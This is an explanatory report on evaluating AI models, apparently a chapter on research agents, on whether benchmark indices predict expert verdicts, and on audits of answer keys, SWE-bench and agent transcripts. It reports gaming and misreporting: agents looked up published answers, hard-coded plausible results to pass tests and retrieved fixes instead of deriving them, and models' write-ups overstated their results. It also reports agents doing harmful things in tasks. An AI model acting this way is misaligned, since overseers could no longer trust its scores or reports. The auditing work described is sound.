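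The agents went wrong when they first had difficulty with those hypotheses. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Judges of the inequality proofs in 2025 often found the same fault, a general claim based on a few cases.

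A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also forgot some of their instructions and exceeded the page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject both papers without review.

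Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results. In five cases, a helper agent misreported a result and the main agent caught the error. The agents also dropped attractive claims when their tests contradicted them. Their final papers therefore reported the results honestly, but those results didn't answer the question.

The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the harness had caused the failure. The model failed in much the same way, although it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted. It also spent its budget differently, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

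The experiment has no equivalent of METR's human-written baseline. The reviewers knew that the papers came from an AI system, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Nobody knows what score they would have given a competent human team that had chosen another approach. Conference standards also vary a lot. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. But differences in taste over borderline papers are unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, and the agent's own reviewer raised many of the same objections.

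Two research questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. They released the reviews and survey responses so others could check them.

Models also fell short on a task that required a new idea and was scored by measurement rather than by a reviewer's opinion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. The evaluation used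 only one human method, and another might have been easier to match.

### Whether benchmark rankings predict these verdicts

A buyer choosing between two models usually has their benchmark scores but no expert reviews. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, ahead of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

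GDPx, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, is a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and Fable 5.2 second in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The table shows these results alongside the others.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Older pair** | **Claude Fable 5.1** | **GPT-6 Astra** |
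| Epoch's index | 166 | 169 |
| Epoch's own tasks | 65% | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| **Newer pair** | **Claude Fable 5.2** | **GPT-6.2 Astra** |
| Epoch's index | 174 | Roughly the same |
| Epoch's own tasks | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% |

Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 on the index's scale. Yet the two roughly tied on Epoch's tasks, while the other pair, which had tied on the index, differed by 17 points. For these four models, the index poorly predicted the differences Epoch's reviewers found.

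Both mismatches are less certain than they look. The October report had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the November report had about as many, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average lead of 17 points would be a little over twice its standard error. That would be good evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at Epoch's work, but the size of its lead would remain very uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 2.9 points on GDPx is even less certain. With 206 tasks, a score of 19% has a standard error of nearly three points if each task counts as a pass or a fail. Safety refusals also lowered both models' scores.

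Some of the disagreement arises because the overall index doesn't show differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but Fable led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. The software engineering score would have been more useful to someone choosing a model to write code.

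These mismatches are compatible with the evidence for a general ability behind benchmark scores, such as Kearns's finding that many tests on the OpenLLM Leaderboard shared one dominant factor. A factor that explains most of the differences across all models can explain few of those among the best. Suppose it explains 81% of the variation in scores on some test across a wide range of models. In a group of leading models where the standard deviation of general ability is only a fifth as large, it would explain about 15%, if everything else that affects the score varied as much as before. The rest would come from things such as a model's strengths in particular fields and the habits it learned in training.

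The index should therefore predict large differences better than small ones, and the available results fit this. Fable 5.2 scored eight points above Fable 5.1 on the index, completed more than twice as many freelance projects and scored 17 points higher in Epoch's reports. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, generally trail the leaders on benchmarks, and they struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks. Each of Epoch's reports covers only six models, so a correlation between index scores and expert verdicts would be very uncertain. Measuring how well the index predicts those verdicts would require verdicts on dozens of models.

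### A growing gap or a delay

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether AI will improve at open-ended work as it has at mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations.

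Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, reached a different conclusion the same month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

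There is good evidence that a gap exists, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. Models completed the engineering in the shadow evaluations but failed at the research, and they did better on Epoch's well-defined tasks than on those that needed judgment. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' verdicts is the most direct measurement of a trend, and that trend nearly disappears when only the leading models are included. Scores have risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whole projects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only on work that can be graded automatically.

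Proof-writing is also a partial precedent for Patel's view. An answer key isn't enough to grade proofs, yet the best models mastered olympiad proofs within about a year. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and a program can check a formal one. Developers have no such program for checking a model's choice of experiments, so progress there may depend on whether models can learn to judge those choices reliably enough to provide the training signal.

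Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in AI reviewers, because the ones in their experiment consistently rejected papers that the experts also rejected. They point out that the experiment included no good papers, so the team could not tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt AI reviewers' judgments.

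Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not test Fable 5 in the first round because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Patel is right, authors should begin to accept some of the agents' papers within a couple of years. Authors will keep rejecting most of the agents' research if the gap is growing, even as models improve at checkable tasks.

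## Audits of the tests and of the transcripts

METR (2026) found that tests can pass code that maintainers would refuse to merge. Tests can also fail good work. Flaws in the benchmark therefore explain part of any apparent gap between a model's score and its competence, and auditors try to find them by checking the tasks, answer keys and transcripts.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Example |
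|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Raises it | The model saw the official bug fix in training |
| Weak tests | Raises it | The tests never try the case the user complained about |
| Shortcuts | Raises it | The agent looks up the answer instead of working it out |
| Wrong answer key | Lowers it | The key to an economics question is mistaken |
| Over-strict tests | Lowers it | The tests accept only one name for a new function |
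| Missing instructions | Lowers it | The tests check a feature that nobody requested |

### Wrong answer keys

MMLU is a long-established set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key was that both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the extra spending and the extra import cancel out.

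The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions, so these errors lowered each model's score by about 1.1 percentage points. That is a small difference on a hard test, but it would account for more than a fifth of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 95%.

Checking only the questions where every model's answer differs from the key misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and all 12 models' answers differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases. The method can't find a wrong key that matches any model's answer, and such a key may have given that model undeserved marks.

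*From Small to Large* (2026), a medical benchmark paper, used a broader audit. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing how any model had answered. The questions included ones that all twelve tested models had missed, ones on which the leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, rejected it in 125 of the 136 cases that the first had flagged. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking.

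Few of the flagged keys were plainly wrong. Where the leading models disagreed, the audit upheld 60 flags, but only four were for wrong keys and two for outdated ones. The other 54 questions were ambiguous or had an equally defensible second answer. The auditor was also a language model, and in 45 cases where most of the models had agreed on an answer other than the key's, it chose that answer too. Those keys may have been wrong, or the models may share a mistake.

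### SWE-bench Verified

Auditors of programming benchmarks have to compare each task's description with its tests, because there is no short answer key to correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped to make. In 2024, OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed fair. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

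OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, found in 35.5%, was tests that require details a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

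Another 18.8% had tests for behavior the description doesn't mention. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the problem's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models would have had almost no room left to improve. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, in the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. An over-strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the official solution over one that works out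 its own equally good solution.

To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some official fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training but, as with the leaked GSM8K problems, it doesn't show how many points the models gained as a result.

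OpenAI's audit also focused on problems that a model often failed, which made it useful for finding tests that reject correct work but poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found agents had passed 5.2% of the problems in the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with incorrect changes.

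Audits can also disagree. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but it also gives the group's earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. The 82 problems OpenAI found to be flawed are 16% of the total, and the problems it didn't audit may also have flaws.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice within months. On the 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

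An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some faults.

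Over-strict tests and missing requirements, the two main faults in SWE-bench Verified, appeared again. A third fault was misleading instructions. One task was to convert table-of-contents entries into text. Its examples showed one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that copied the examples exactly would fail.

The fourth fault, low-coverage tests, favours the model. If a task asks for a way to register without an email address and every test supplies one, a model can pass without adding the feature. The two reviews differed most on this fault. Engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

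*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines how much unstated requirements affect agents' results. Ding's program checked each test in SWE-Milestone, a programming benchmark with 98 graded milestones, for names and file paths that an agent could not infer from the description, and found them in 25 milestones. Parts of the code that depended on such a detail failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that didn't. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests for that part stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

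Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged. The fault is also avoidable. Across four other benchmarks, it affected at least a third of the tasks when their descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

### What a score of 80% can mean

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of which are faulty and may pass bad work or fail good work. A model scores 80%. The table shows three possibilities consistent with that score.

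| Passes on the 70 fair tasks | Passes on the 30 faulty tasks | Undeserved passes | Undeserved failures | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The model may have solved anywhere from half to all of the tasks. In the middle row, the errors cancel, as the two wrong products did in the payroll example, so the score is correct by luck.

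Knowing the type of each fault narrows the range. If the engineers' labels for SWE-bench Pro are right, and only low-coverage tests give undeserved passes, then at most 9.4 points of the model's 80.3% score are undeserved. The model would have solved at least 71% of the tasks, and possibly all of them. But a score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, and the engineers labeled only 551 as fair or mainly too lenient. So the model must have passed at least 36 tasks whose tests they thought were likely to reject correct work. It may have guessed the unstated details or seen the official fix, or the engineers may have been too severe.

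Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing all of them, that would explain only 34 points of the 57-point rise in scores. The other 23 points must come from the fair tasks, where the success rate rose by at least 35 percentage points. Some of those successes may not reflect an ability to write the fix. According to Hyrax (2026), researchers at the software company Cursor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it.

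OpenAI's audit is good evidence against taking the 80.3% score at face value. It doesn't establish what the score should have been, because nobody knows how the model would have done on fair versions of the broken tasks. Finding out requires repairing the tasks and rerunning the model.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks separates two conditions that a score has to meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a leaked answer violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work only if the agent completed the task, which a weak test does not ensure.

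Their clearest example comes from τ-bench, the customer-service test. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% reported for an agent based on GPT-4o. Without this comparison, a reader might take 35% as a sign of modest skill.

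Zhu and colleagues drew the checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks and their own experience, then applied it to ten of them. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, too narrow a range of test inputs overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, faulty text matching overstated success by 5.2%.

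They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Unlike the KernelBench and WebArena results, this finding shows only that the grader could be exploited, not that any published score was inflated.

Many of the checklist's remedies are simple, such as clearing leftover data before each new task, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and proving that each task is possible by providing a program that solves it. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

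### Reading the transcripts

Auditing the tasks can reveal a shortcut, but finding out whether agents took it requires reading the transcripts. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, and one shared system ran them all and recorded every model call and its price. Before this, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

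Accounting for cost alone changed some comparisons. On a web-browsing test, running GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run did at least as well as the most expensive one. Raising a model's reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

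The researchers then used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for specified behaviour, and found that some agents had taken shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent found the benchmark's published answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results into their programs to pass the tests.

Scores also did not reflect how serious a failure was. An agent that declines to answer and an agent that exposes a customer's credit card details both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues found agents doing things that would have serious consequences in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

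Other transcripts suggested that scores were too low. In roughly 40% of failed attempts on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents sometimes succeeded despite them. AssistantBench's instructions also prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information.

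The largest single error was in a harness. The official τ-bench code included an agent whose prompt contained real examples from the test. The researchers found this only after paying for the runs and had to discard that agent's results.

The transcripts also provide evidence about how errors accumulate in long tasks. Agents that corrected a failed tool call or a missed instruction during an attempt were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Correcting and checking probably help, but easier tasks may also give agents more opportunity to do both. If task difficulty explains part of the difference in success, these figures overstate the benefit.

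Automated reading of transcripts makes errors, as model judges do on proofs. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how often the flags were right but not how many shortcuts the tool missed, so the eight cases of published answers are a minimum. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current agents.

### When the score changes and the model doesn't

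Even when a task is sound, a model's score can depend on how the test is run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available to an agent can change its score by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the models it retested scored significantly higher.

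According to a post listed on Backlist, correcting 31% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench raised every model's score by 6 to 12 points. Someone comparing an old model's score on the original version with a new model's score on the corrected one could mistake this increase for progress.

Settings matter less on short questions. Epoch AI tested an open model from OpenAI on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, using different prompts and degrees of randomness, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a score in that range has a standard error of about three points, and the differences were not statistically significant.

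### Public reviews of benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for design faults that checking individual tasks would not reveal. About half of the benchmarks tested an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition, and 38% reused material from existing tests or exams. Even an accurate answer key doesn't make a score meaningful if nobody has defined what the questions measure. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the reviewers work, gives the example of a model that passes a medical exam, though the exam tests only a small part of what a doctor does.

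The review makes eight recommendations. One is to measure only the intended ability. A test that requires an agent to guess a function's name violates this. The other recommendations include preparing for leaked answers, using statistics to compare models, and analysing their errors.

Epoch AI began publishing reviews of individual benchmarks in October 2026, rating each as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to judge. In a batch of eight that Mantell and Stewart announced later that month, Epoch verified one benchmark and found three flawed. It could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, and Epoch may have chosen these because they were widely used or had already been questioned.

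*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks.

When auditors remove faulty tasks from a benchmark, the new score depends on which tasks they examined. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, and auditors examine only the 20 it failed and remove ten as unfair. The score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%. If they also checked the passes and removed ten that the model didn't deserve, the score would be 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. If they removed 30 such passes, it would be 50 out of 60, or 83%. The new score is therefore easier to interpret if the auditors also checked a random sample of the tasks the model passed.
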